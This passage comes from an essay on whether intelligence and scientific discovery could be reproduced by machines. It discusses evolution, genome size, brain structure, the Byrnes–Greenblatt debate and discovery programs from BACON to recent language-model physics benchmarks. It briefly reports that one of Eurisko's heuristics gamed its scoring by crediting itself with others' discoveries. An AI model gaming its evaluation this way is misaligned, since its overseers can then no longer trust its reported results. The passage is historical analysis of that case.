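On the self-indication assumption, the selection effect is not a problem. Easy evolution would produce 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as hard evolution would, and even evidence that favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one could not outweigh that. But the same assumption makes it certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, provided we gave that idea a nonzero prior probability. It also settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence, so it is not a safe basis for the cost premise. On the self-sampling assumption, we learn very little from the fact that we evolved, and we have to look at the details of how it happened.

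### Clever animals and lucky steps

The selection effect guarantees only that every step needed for human intelligence happened once, among our own ancestors. So if a similar ability evolved separately in another line of animals, it probably wasn't very hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools too, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, are a third case.

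This rules out the idea that getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's took extraordinary luck, but not other possibilities. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and if neurons evolved only once, their origin could have been arbitrarily unlikely. (Some biologists now think that comb jellies evolved neurons independently, which would weaken this worry.) An obscure feature of the shared ancestor could have made its descendants' brains unusually easy to improve. Crows may also think in a way that can't be extended to human-level thought, much as a chess program's methods are of little use for anything else. No other animal has reached our level, but this is weaker evidence that the step is difficult than it seems, since the first species to get there may prevent others from following.

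The timing of intelligence on Earth gives another kind of evidence, using a model that the physicist Brandon Carter introduced and the economist Robin Hanson extended. In this model, a step is hard if the expected wait for it is longer than a planet stays habitable. If intelligence requires *n* hard steps in order, and each has a constant small chance per year once the previous one is complete, then the chance that all of them happen within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left, so intelligence arrived about 80% of the way through that total. The model implies that intelligence arrives that early on about 0.8^*n* of the planets where it evolves at all.

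The share is 80% with one hard step and 21% with seven, which is why Shulman's slides give zero to seven as the likely range. It falls to about 1% with twenty steps and two in ten billion with a hundred. So luck might account for a few steps on the way to human intelligence, but not hundreds, and ordinary selection must have produced most of the progress. The same model makes it unlikely that more than one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, because that is only about a 750th of the Earth's history.

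The timing of evolution on Earth also counts against the idea that intelligence is very easy to evolve. If it usually took a hundred million years, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet.

We can use the model to limit how many hard steps there were, but not to work out how hard each one was. Hanson illustrates this with a burglar who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where we hear only about the burglars who succeed. On average, these burglars spend a minute or so on each easy lock and perhaps a quarter of an hour on each hard one. This holds even if one of the locks would normally take a million years, because anyone who took that long would have failed.

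The online forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* supposes that intelligence has an easy part, which selection can improve gradually, and a hard part, which contains most of the complexity. In this scenario, a crude substitute for the hard part serves for a long time until the real one appears by sheer luck, and selection then goes on improving the easy part. Progress would look gradual, with clever animals on many branches, but engineers could not expect to repeat the lucky step by rerunning evolution. They might still be able to copy the result by studying brains.

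### The cost of rerunning evolution

Shulman and Bostrom also estimated how much computing power it would take to reproduce the evolution of intelligence. They counted only nervous systems, leaving out the evolution of cells and metabolism because engineers already have computers and electricity. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, a generous assumption, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. They multiplied this by ten to account for all other animals.

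A program would have to simulate those 10^25 neurons for a billion years. To finish in a year, it would have to run a billion times faster than life, which is equivalent to simulating 10^34 neurons in real time. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations per second, and cruder models that lump neurons together might take a thousandth as much. A realistic model of a neuron's electrical behaviour takes about a million, and more detail can multiply that by up to 10,000. Shulman and Bostrom put the total at 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, but their inputs multiply out to about 10^34 at the low end, so 10^31 looks a thousand times too small.

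Even 10^31 is beyond any existing computer. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote reached 10^16, and today's largest reach about 10^18. At the 1.5-fold yearly growth in computing power per dollar that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the remaining 10^13-fold increase would take about 74 years for the same money.

Evolving intelligence in software could take far less computation than this, because natural selection was not directed at intelligence. Much of it acted on other traits, such as those involved in the arms race between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and selection often worked against bigger brains because they use a lot of energy and mature slowly. Engineers could avoid all of this. Shulman and Bostrom say that the reduction might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they have no good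 way to tell which.

However, the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world the animals lived in. Evolution took place in the physical world, so it needed no simulation. A simplified simulation might work as well as a realistic one, or better if its designers built it to reward reasoning, but nobody has shown this for general intelligence. Using robots in the real world would avoid the need for simulation but could take millions of years.

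Evolution also differs from current AI training in a more basic way. The AI researcher Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that an animal's brain goes through billions of learning steps before selection makes one small change to the inherited design, and everything the brain learned is then lost. People escaped this loss through culture, the main rival to bigger or better brains as an explanation of human success. Language model training also avoids it, because each learning step builds directly on the last. The huge amount of computation needed to rerun evolution is therefore a strong objection to the recipe, but a weak one to the cost premise, which allows any method.

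### What the genome can hold

The size of the human genome is also relevant to the simplicity premise. Whatever a baby knows or can do without learning has to come mostly from its DNA, which doesn't hold much information. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome takes 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. A person has two copies, but they are nearly identical, so the second adds very little.

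The useful part of the genome is probably small. Comparisons between mammals suggest that selection has preserved only about a tenth of it, while the rest has changed more or less freely. That tenth would be about 78 megabytes, or roughly 26,000 pages of plain text, and only part of it concerns the brain.

By contrast, an adult brain has about 86 billion neurons and about 10^14 connections between them. Naming one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a plain list of where each connection leads would take around 450,000 gigabytes, more than half a million times as much as the genome can hold. The genome therefore has to contain rules for growing a brain rather than a wiring diagram, and the rest has to come from chance, growth and experience. The genome's counterpart in AI is the code that trains a language model, which is much smaller than the trained model.

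The 775 megabytes are a limit on how much design information evolution could have stored, but the limit for a program that does the same job might be somewhat higher. DNA does nothing without a cell to read it, and the cell relies on chemistry to fold proteins and assemble them. A programmer would have to simulate all of that or find a shortcut, and the genome's length does not account for what this would add to the program.

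The genome's length also doesn't limit how much computation its products need. A program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible game would fit on a page, but it would need far longer than the Sun's lifetime to choose a first move. A brain has to run for decades before it contributes anything to science. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at that rate a person's education and early career would take around 10^24 operations.

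That is feasible, since training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. But human knowledge took many lifetimes to build. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born, and thirty years of brain computation for each of them would come to about 10^35 operations, roughly six billion times as many as training GPT-4 took. Most of those people had no time for research, and copies of a program can share what they learn, so software might need far less. Even so, the gap shows how much more computation the from-scratch version of the claim requires than the head-start version.

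A short genome also does not mean that the program is easy to find, since Levin's blind search would be useless even for a program a thousandth as long.

### One learning mechanism or many

If the genome stores rules, they could describe one general learning mechanism or a large collection of special ones. Either would fit in the genome's 775 megabytes, but a single mechanism would support the simplicity premise much more strongly.

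The best-known evidence for a general mechanism comes from ferrets. In 1988 Mriganka Sur and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported damaging the usual pathways for sight and hearing in newborn ferrets, so that nerves from the eye grew into the part of the brain that normally passes sound signals to the auditory cortex. Cells in the auditory cortex then began to respond to light. In 2000 the group reported that the rewired cortex had developed clusters of cells tuned to lines at particular angles, like those in the visual cortex. In a separate experiment, ferrets that had to rely on the rewired pathway responded to flashes as sights rather than sounds.

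Much of what makes visual cortex visual therefore comes from its input. However, the map of angles was less orderly than in normal visual cortex, and the animals' vision was less sharp. The experiment also swapped one sense for another in newborns, which falls far short of showing that the same tissue can learn algebra.

The cortex also looks similar all over. Nearly all of it has about six layers of cells, connected in much the same way, and in 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part carries out the same basic operation on different inputs. But anatomists found enough differences a century ago to divide the cortex into about fifty areas. For example, the layer that receives most of the signals from the senses is thick in the primary visual cortex and almost missing in the motor cortex. These differences could be adjustments to one design or signs of several, and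 nobody knows enough about what the circuit computes to tell.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel studied whether the human brain is special in its basic makeup. She developed a method that dissolves brain tissue into a uniform soup of cell nuclei, which can be sampled and counted. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. This is about what one would expect in a primate brain of that size. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, but fewer than 6 billion of them are in the cortex.

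If our brain is an ordinary primate brain with more neurons, then evolution may have made science possible by scaling up an existing mechanism, much as engineers have improved language models by making them larger. But in 2014 another group, using a different counting method, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as a person. Pilot whales have no hands and no writing, so they may be a poor test of what that many neurons can do, but they show that a large number of cortical neurons is not enough for intellectual progress.

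Other evidence suggests that the brain has specialised structure that doesn't depend on experience. In 1999 Justin Crowley and Lawrence Katz removed the eyes of very young ferrets and found that the visual cortex still developed separate stripes of input for the left and right eye. Human babies less than an hour old follow a moving face-like pattern further with their eyes than a scrambled one. Newly hatched chicks that have never seen anything prefer patterns of dots that move like a living animal.

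The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour is innate, and that an animal's apparent learning often relies on wiring rules that evolution has refined over millions of years. On that view, AI researchers who look for one powerful learning rule are trying to achieve in a single training run what animals achieve through both evolution and a lifetime of learning.

The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because a general learner could start with a few built-in biases about what to attend to. A baby who looks at faces, for example, gets a lot of practice at recognising them. The simplicity premise depends on how many of these biases there are, but these experiments identify individual biases without showing how many remain to be found.

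### Byrnes's argument from what people have built

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, draws the boldest conclusion from this evidence. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he says he thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that today's AI lacks. He describes the cortex as having about 100 million repeating units and a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. He doesn't defend this description in detail, but he says that anyone who rejects it should still accept that the whole brain's design fits in a small genome. Like Deutsch, he adds that little evolution separates us from chimpanzees.

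Byrnes's main evidence is that people invented farming, science, computers and rockets with no change to the brain's design, though none of these has much to do with life on the African savannah. Nobody gave them examples to learn from. He says that if people were like current AI systems, they could do only parts of founding a company by themselves, and other intelligent beings, perhaps angels, would have to keep stepping in to set tasks and keep the project on track. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he makes a similar point about mathematicians, who invented mathematics without any proof-checking software.

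He argues that language models get nearly all their ability from imitating human text, so they improve quickly at first and then level off near existing human knowledge. He expects a model that keeps retraining on its own conclusions to lock in its mistakes and get worse. People can avoid this because they notice when ideas don't fit together, an ability he discusses in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*.

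Byrnes also cites Nicaraguan Sign Language. Deaf children who came together in new schools in Nicaragua from the late 1970s had no shared sign language, and within a few years they had created one with its own grammar. Byrnes says a language model trained without any grammatical language would never do this. But the example could also count against his argument, because linguists who believe in an innate capacity for grammar cite the same children as evidence. If they are right, the children relied on innate structure specialised for grammar, and a general learning algorithm would not have been enough.

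The larger argument has a gap too. It shows that humanity needed no outside teacher, but each person since the earliest times has learned from other people and from a physical world that provides endless data. Byrnes also has to explain the long stasis that Deutsch describes. Byrnes's evidence therefore supports the claim that the inherited part of the process is short. It is weaker evidence that this part would be enough without a society, although a group of programs could in principle form one.

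Byrnes also makes much riskier claims about how much computation and research would be needed. He guesses that software with the right algorithm could reach human level, starting from nothing, with a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. For GPT-4, a thousandth would be about 2 × 10^22 operations, which ten of the data-centre chips he mentions could perform in about three weeks. He also guesses that once such a system did anything impressive, at most 30 person-years of further research would make it far better than people at nearly everything. He hopes nobody finds the algorithm soon, because he thinks the result would probably be disastrous.

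Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied under the post that progress would be slower. He says a simple core can still take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but the models took many years of research to reach their present state, and the brain looks much more complicated to him. He also expects researchers to find weak, inefficient versions of a new method first, which they could combine with language models or run on very large computers. He thinks someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single gaming chip.

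Byrnes had compared his imagined system to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach a skilled player's level and very little more to become superhuman. Greenblatt answers that programs took many years to pass through the human range at chess and Go. From the training records of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, he estimates that each tenfold increase in computation improved the program by two to four standard deviations of human skill. Going from a skilled player to far beyond the world champion, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations, would then take 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI systems in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase once they match the best people. At that rate, the same gain would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

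Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree mainly about the cost premise. Greenblatt can accept that the brain's learning algorithm has a short description and still expect years of expensive work between a first version and a good one. The history of language models supports his view. Their basic design has been public since 2017, and much of the improvement since then has come from more data, more computation and many small refinements. Byrnes answers that this history reflects how language models work, and that a more brain-like algorithm would depend much less on data and computation, though nobody can check that until somebody builds one.

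## How individuals make discoveries, and the first programs that copied them

Whatever learning algorithm the brain runs, a person working on a problem has to come up with ideas and choose which to keep. Psychologists study this process through laboratory puzzles and the notebooks and sketches of famous creators. From the 1950s onwards, computer scientists tried to program the same steps. Their programs test the mechanism premise on single discoveries, and because the programmers had to write out every rule, we can also see how many rules they needed.

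### Blind variation and selective retention

In 1960 Donald Campbell argued that any real gain in knowledge needs a way of producing variations, a consistent test for choosing among them, and a way of preserving the ones that pass. He thought the variations had to be blind, because people who already know which idea will work aren't discovering anything. To get beyond what they know, they have to try things without knowing whether they'll work, and most of those will fail.

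Simonton explains in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* that Campbell never strictly defined "blind," but wanted trials to be independent of the conditions in which they occur, and a correct trial to be no more likely at one point in the series than at another. Blind trials need not be random, so a radar beam that sweeps the sky in a fixed order is blind if the order has nothing to do with where the aircraft are. Campbell knew that people usually search much less wastefully, using hunches and rules of thumb to narrow the search, but he held that these are themselves the results of earlier blind variation.

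The psychologist Dean Simonton has been Campbell's main advocate since the 1980s. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, supplies the missing definitions with three numbers between 0 and 1, all from the point of view of the person who has the idea:

- *p* is the probability that the idea comes to mind at the start.
- *u* is how useful the idea finally turns out to be.
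- *v* is how much the person knew beforehand about its usefulness.

creativity: *c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

sightedness: *s* = *p* × *u* × *v*

The closer *v* is to 0, the blinder the idea. A mathematician who solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula thinks of the formula at once and knows it will work, so *p*, *u* and *v* are all 1. The idea's sightedness is 1 and its creativity is 0. For an accidental discovery like the one in the story of Archimedes in his bath, *p* and *v* are 0 and *u* is 1, so sightedness is 0 and creativity is 1. Suppose an idea is unlikely to come to mind (*p* = 0.1), turns out very useful (*u* = 0.9), and came with a fair hunch that it would work (*v* = 0.5). Its creativity is then about 0.41 and its sightedness about 0.05.

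These formulas make the theory's central claim true almost by definition. Surprise is one of the factors multiplied to give *c*, so an idea whose worth the person could foresee automatically gets a low score. Simonton acknowledges that the claim can look like a tautology. He also simulated 10,000 imaginary ideas and found that the most creative were the least sighted, but the simulation only plots one formula against the other, so it is not evidence about people.

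The theory does predict that people will produce many useless ideas on the way to a discovery, and that the quality of their ideas will not rise steadily, so they will sometimes go back to one they had put aside. Simonton's best-known evidence is the 45 numbered and dated sketches that Pablo Picasso made for his painting *Guernica*. Simonton cut the sketches into 79 figures and asked people to arrange them in the order that best showed progress towards the finished work. Their arrangements agreed strongly with one another but differed from the order in which Picasso had drawn the figures, which Simonton takes as a sign of false starts and backtracking.

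Simonton grants that a case like this illustrates the theory but doesn't confirm it. He would like a large, representative sample of well-documented discoveries. He says the theory would be false as an account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people typically got their best ideas on the first try. He has also withdrawn some of his earlier claims, including that the theory is Darwinian and that the variations have to be random.

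The psychologist Liane Gabora thinks the framework is fundamentally wrong. In *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity* (2011), she argues that selection explains improvement only when the variation is close to random. If expertise steers people towards good ideas, the steering explains the improvement. She thinks human memory does steer them, because one memory can evoke others that share its features, so a creative person comes up with a few promising ideas instead of many blind ones.

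She adds that selection works only if all candidates face the same test. One of Picasso's unused sketches shows a mother carrying her dead child up a ladder. Drawing it would have changed his conception of the painting, so he judged the next sketch by a different standard. People also pass on ideas with their own improvements, whereas children do not inherit traits their parents acquired, such as a tattoo. Picasso's apparent backtracking may have been a move to another part of the picture, and other people may have judged progress differently than he did.

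Gabora's alternative is "honing", in which a person reworks a half-formed idea until it becomes definite, and their understanding of the world changes as they do so. Her example is a designer who can't think of a new kind of chair, goes home and throws beanbags to his baby. The next day he looks at his drawing again and realises that a big beanbag could mould to a whole body.

Most of Gabora's objections apply to the Darwinian version that Simonton has given up. She anticipated this retreat and said it left little more than the familiar observation that people generate ideas and then assess them, which seems fair. But the argument about progress doesn't need creativity to be Darwinian. A program can pass on acquired changes and revise its test after every trial while still following a rule at each step. Gabora doesn't give rules for honing, but her description doesn't require any step that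 a rule couldn't carry out.

The dispute matters more for the cost premise. Levin's search showed how much computation completely blind variation takes, so if people make discoveries with a reasonable amount of effort, most of their guesses are probably as well informed as Gabora thinks. A programmer then has to supply the knowledge behind those guesses, which a person takes years to learn.

### Whether discovery has a logic

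Campbell later linked his theory to Popper's account of science as a series of guesses and attempts to refute them. Yet Popper denied that there could be a procedure for the guessing. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he wrote that there is no logical method of having new ideas and that every discovery contains "an irrational element". He thought logic applied only once somebody had proposed a theory and others were working out what would refute it, and he left the question of how the scientist thought of it to psychologists.

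Herbert Simon, an economist, psychologist and founder of AI, answered Popper in a 1973 paper, *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* He thought Popper had confused the question of whether a pattern in past data will continue to hold, which nobody can guarantee, with the question of whether some ways of finding a pattern in the data are better than others. For example, one could look for a formula for the numbers 2, 5, 10, 17 and 26 by writing down formulas at random and checking each of them. Or one could subtract each number from the next to get 3, 5, 7 and 9, see that these go up by 2 each time, and conclude that the formula contains a square (it is *n*² + 1). The second way is much faster, and it follows a rule that a teacher can write down.

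Simon saw discovery as a search through possible steps, guided by heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often help but don't guarantee success. In 1956 he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had applied this idea in the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. It worked backwards from a theorem through statements that would imply it, looking for one that was already proved. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter, one of them more elegantly than Whitehead and Russell had.

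Popper could have accepted most of this, because a heuristic that often fails is not a logic in his sense. But his denial does little to weaken the mechanism premise, because a machine can make a guess without having a logical route to it. Popper's irrational element would refute the premise only if no combination of rules and random numbers could imitate it, and he gave no argument for that.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

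In the late 1970s Langley began to apply Simon's idea to empirical science with a series of programs named after Francis Bacon, the philosopher who had hoped to turn science into a method. According to Thagard, the programs in the 1987 book arrived at laws including ones associated with Boyle, Ohm, Kepler, Coulomb, Snell, Black and Joule. The simplest BACON program depends on three main rules.

1. If a quantity has nearly the same value in every case, report that it is constant.
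2. If two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio and treat it as a new quantity.
3. If one quantity rises as another falls, calculate their product and treat it as a new quantity.

Johannes Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, *D*, to the time it takes to orbit it, *P*. If we measure *D* in units of the Earth's distance and *P* in years, both are 1 for the Earth. The table shows the results of applying the rules to the figures for Mercury, the Earth and Jupiter.

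| Quantity | Mercury | Earth | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* | 0.387 | 1 | 5.203 |
| *P* | 0.241 | 1 | 11.862 |
| *D*/*P* | 1.606 | 1 | 0.439 |
| *D*²/*P* | 0.621 | 1 | 2.282 |
| *D*³/*P*² | 0.998 | 1 | 1.001 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so the program uses rule 2 to form *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program uses rule 3 to multiply it by *D*, which gives *D*²/*P*. That product rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies them to get *D*³/*P*², whose values all lie within about 0.2% of 1. With a tolerance for small errors, the program applies rule 1 and reports that *D*³/*P*² is constant, which is Kepler's third law.

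Kepler published his first two laws in 1609 and needed another ten years to publish the third. Much of the difference between his work and BACON's is in the top two rows of the table. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, criticise BACON and similar programs for starting from representations that people had coded by hand. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways of interpreting them. He tried to explain the spacing of the planets by nesting the five regular solids inside one another, and he looked for musical harmonies in their speeds. BACON's programmers knew which two columns contained the law and gave the program only those.

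Even the number 0.241 depends on a theory. Seen from the Earth, Mercury never strays far from the Sun, so on average it takes a whole year to go round the sky. The period of 0.241 years, or 88 days, only appears if we assume that Mercury and the Earth both circle the Sun. So the figures the program started from already depended on Copernicus's theory.

Chalmers and colleagues reject the defence that another program could choose the variables and pass them to BACON. They think perception can't be separated from the rest of thought, even in principle, because what people see in a situation depends on what they are trying to do with it. They aren't arguing against machines, and offer their own program, Copycat, which solves puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?" Copycat builds its description of the letters while it looks for the analogy, and can regroup the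 letters if the first description doesn't lead to an answer.

Simon argued that finding a law in data is one part of discovery and that BACON modeled that part. In 1990, to test people on the same step, he and Yulin Qin gave 14 university students data on the planets without saying what the numbers represented, and four found Kepler's third law. This supports Simon's claim that ordinary problem solving is enough for this step. It also suggests that this step was not what made Kepler's discovery hard, since some students did it in one sitting.

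A later version of BACON could also introduce new variables. For Ohm's law, it had the current for each combination of battery and wire, but no measurements of voltage or resistance. It assigned each battery and each wire a number to fit the currents, and these numbers correspond to voltage and resistance. Simon thought that finding a good representation was a search through a space of possible representations. But a computer can easily choose among quantities on a list, since 20 quantities make only 190 pairs to try. The hard part is getting the right quantities onto the list, and Chalmers and colleagues had the stronger argument on this point, since the programmers had to do it themselves.

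### AM and Eurisko

In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote a program that chose its own topics instead of explaining data it was given. AM, for Automated Mathematician, began with about 115 basic concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 heuristics. It kept an agenda of possible tasks, scored each for how interesting it was likely to be, and always worked on the one with the highest score. The tasks included finding examples of a concept, generalising it, and looking at its extreme cases.

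AM's route to prime numbers shows how this worked. Very few of its lists turned out to be equal, so it loosened its test for equality until any two lists of the same length passed, which amounts to the concept of a number. It went on to addition, multiplication and divisors. A heuristic about extreme cases then led it to numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. It also proposed, without proof, that every number has a single factorisation into primes and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The second proposal is known as Goldbach's conjecture and remains unproved.

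After that, AM produced less and less of interest. Lenat at first blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets and which gave little guidance about numbers. So he wrote Eurisko, which could change its own heuristics using the methods AM had used on mathematical concepts. Its best-known success was in a war game called *Traveller*, in which players design fleets of spaceships within a budget. The other players thought Eurisko's fleet of many slow, heavily armoured ships was ridiculous, but it won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982. Lenat had pruned its results each morning, and he estimated his own share of the credit at 60%.

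Eurisko needed a way to evaluate its own heuristics, and the one Lenat supplied was easy to exploit. One heuristic looked for valuable new results and added its own name to the list of their discoverers, so its score rose almost to the maximum although it had discovered nothing.

In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown published a better explanation of why AM had worked and then stopped. AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and created new concepts by making small changes to these programs. Lisp grew out of mathematics, so a small change to a short Lisp program often gives another meaningful mathematical concept. As the concepts became more advanced, the programs got longer, and a small change to a long program usually gives nonsense. Simple variation therefore worked only while useful ideas lay close together in the search space.

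Critics also pointed out that Lenat had named and interpreted many of AM's discoveries. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna found that parts of his published account did not match the program.

Lenat concluded that a program needs a great deal of knowledge before it can learn much on its own. He spent most of the rest of his career on Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. Finding a field in which gains stop once programmers stop adding rules would undermine the simplicity premise, and this case comes close. But his and Brown's diagnosis also suggests another remedy, making better variations. In recent systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to programs, and an automatic test scores the results.

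### Programs that find equations

Later equation finders depended less on human-like rules and more on computing power. Eureqa, which Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson described in 2009, starts with random formulas and improves them by variation and selection. SINDy, from 2016, builds equations only from a list of terms that its user supplies. For the acceleration of a falling ball, the list could include a constant, the speed *v*, *v*² and *v*³. SINDy fits all of them to the data and repeatedly drops the ones that contribute little, which should leave only the constant, for gravity, and *v*², for air resistance.

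In 2020 Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark tested a program called AI Feynman on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. It recovered all of them, while the best earlier software recovered 71. The program checks the data for properties such as symmetry and uses them to break a problem into smaller ones, which it solves separately. This takes less computation than blind search. Equation finders have also produced new results. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), Shalyt, Regev and colleagues mention a candidate formula that predicts how concentrated dark matter is from the mass of the cosmic structures around it.

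Agents built on language models can now choose the experiments as well. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents in 22 simulated worlds whose laws differ from ours. In some, gravity weakens unusually fast with distance, and others have invisible particles or extra dimensions. In each round, the agent chooses where to place test particles and receives noisy records of how they move. At the end, it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion. To pass, it has to predict new paths accurately and score at least 0.9 out of 1 on the explanation, which another language model marks against a human-written rubric.

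Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 22% on a single attempt and 36% in five. Both usually failed when the world contained something hidden, such as a third kind of particle, so choosing the variables is still the hard part. But GPT-5.4, an earlier model, passed only 4.5% of the worlds in five attempts, and the May 2026 scores will probably be beaten soon. The worlds are variations on ideas physicists already had, so success would not show that a model can think of an entirely new kind of law.

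GPT-5.5 predicted paths more accurately than Claude Opus 4.7, but its explanations were no better. Its explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, while its predictions kept improving. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that it picks a law early and then adjusts the numbers in it.

### Prediction without explanation

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a more extreme case of the same gap in 2025. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they trained a network of the type used for language models on ten million simulated solar systems. The network learned to predict a planet's next position very accurately from its earlier ones. They then trained it a little more to predict the force on a planet. If it had organised what it learned around Newton's law of gravity, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions were badly wrong. When the researchers used an equation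 finder to look for the law behind the predicted forces, they got a different meaningless formula for each sample of solar systems.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because planets in these systems move on ellipses, and anything that can continue an ellipse can predict the next position without calculating a force. Kepler predicted orbits that way before Newton was born. The training also didn't reward short descriptions of the data. The result shows that very accurate prediction is poor evidence that a network has learned a law, but it doesn't show that networks can't learn laws.

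Kepler's formula was useful to Newton in a way that a list of accurate predictions would not have been, because the inverse-square law of gravity follows from it in two lines of algebra. A planet on a circular orbit accelerates towards the Sun in proportion to *D*/*P*². By Kepler's third law, *P*² is proportional to *D*³, so the acceleration is proportional to *D*/*D*³, or 1/*D*².

Shalyt and colleagues think that AI's contributions to physics are following the history of the subject in reverse. People began with patterns. Ancient astronomers knew that 235 lunar months take almost exactly 19 years, and could predict the Moon's phases from that without any theory of its motion. Formulas that fit the data, such as Kepler's, came later, followed by theories built on general principles, such as Newton's and Einstein's. AI started with formulas, in programs such as BACON and Eureqa. Its most prominent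 successes since then are AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather, and neither contains an explicit law that a person could read off.

The pattern depends on which systems one counts. Shalyt and colleagues say it reflects what researchers choose to work on and isn't a strict timeline. Equation finders have also kept improving. Some subjects may have no simple theory to find. Physicists often get compact laws because they can study one scale at a time and ignore the details at others, but in much of chemistry and biology the scales are mixed together, and accurate prediction may be the best anyone can do. AlphaFold fits Sutton's version of the simplicity premise quite well, since a fairly short training procedure produced a very complicated predictor. But it doesn't provide something like Kepler's formula, which the next scientist can take apart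 and use.

Shalyt and colleagues divide discoveries in physics into solutions or predictions, new laws, and new frameworks such as calculus or general relativity. They find AI examples of the first two but none of the third. They argue that new ideas are easy to generate, but the judgement to tell which are worth years of work is scarce. Language models also learn to give answers that most experts would accept, while a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most experts at first.

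They argue that models lack this judgement because good physicists rarely write down how they choose problems, which leaves little to learn from. This is plausible but incomplete. Scientists leave a large record of the questions they chose and what became of the answers, and a program could learn from that record even if the reasons were never written down. The record is lopsided, though, because people seldom publish the problems they gave up on.

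## Experiments on knowledge passed between people and between AI agents

A discovery adds to intellectual progress only if other people take it up and keep it, and they often keep it without knowing why it works. Bitter manioc, a staple root in the tropics, releases cyanide when eaten raw. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, leave parts of it to stand for days, and then bake it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich points out that they can't say what most of the steps are for. A cook who tried to shorten the recipe would probably go wrong, because boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but the remaining cyanide does damage over years. Portuguese traders took manioc to West Africa without the recipe, and chronic cyanide poisoning from it is still a problem in parts of the continent.

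### How culture accumulates

The manioc recipe is a case of cumulative culture, since no one cook is likely to have worked it all out. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others*, a brain-imaging study of toolmaking, describes faithful copying and innovation as two drivers of such growth. Under the "ratcheting" hypothesis, faithful copying preserves each improvement until somebody adds the next. It also matters whom people copy and how many of them there are.

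Suppose a recipe has 20 steps and a learner gets each step right 95% of the time. She learns the whole recipe about 36% of the time, so a chain of ten learners, each copying the one before, preserves it about once in 28,000 attempts. Now suppose each generation has eight learners who all copy someone with the whole recipe. At least one of them learns all of it about 97% of the time, so the recipe survives ten generations about 75% of the time. This requires learners to be able to tell who has the complete recipe.

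Improvements spread the same way. A learner occasionally improves a step, and the next generation copies her. Evidence can also build up across generations. *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation* (Hardy, Krafft and colleagues, 2022) treats a chain of generations as one large Bayesian calculation, in which people revise probabilities as evidence comes in. Each person starts from a predecessor's conclusion and adjusts it using their own evidence, so later people benefit from evidence they never saw. This rule is short and mechanical, but it is open to Deutsch's objection that it only chooses among guesses people already have.

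### Better wheels without better understanding

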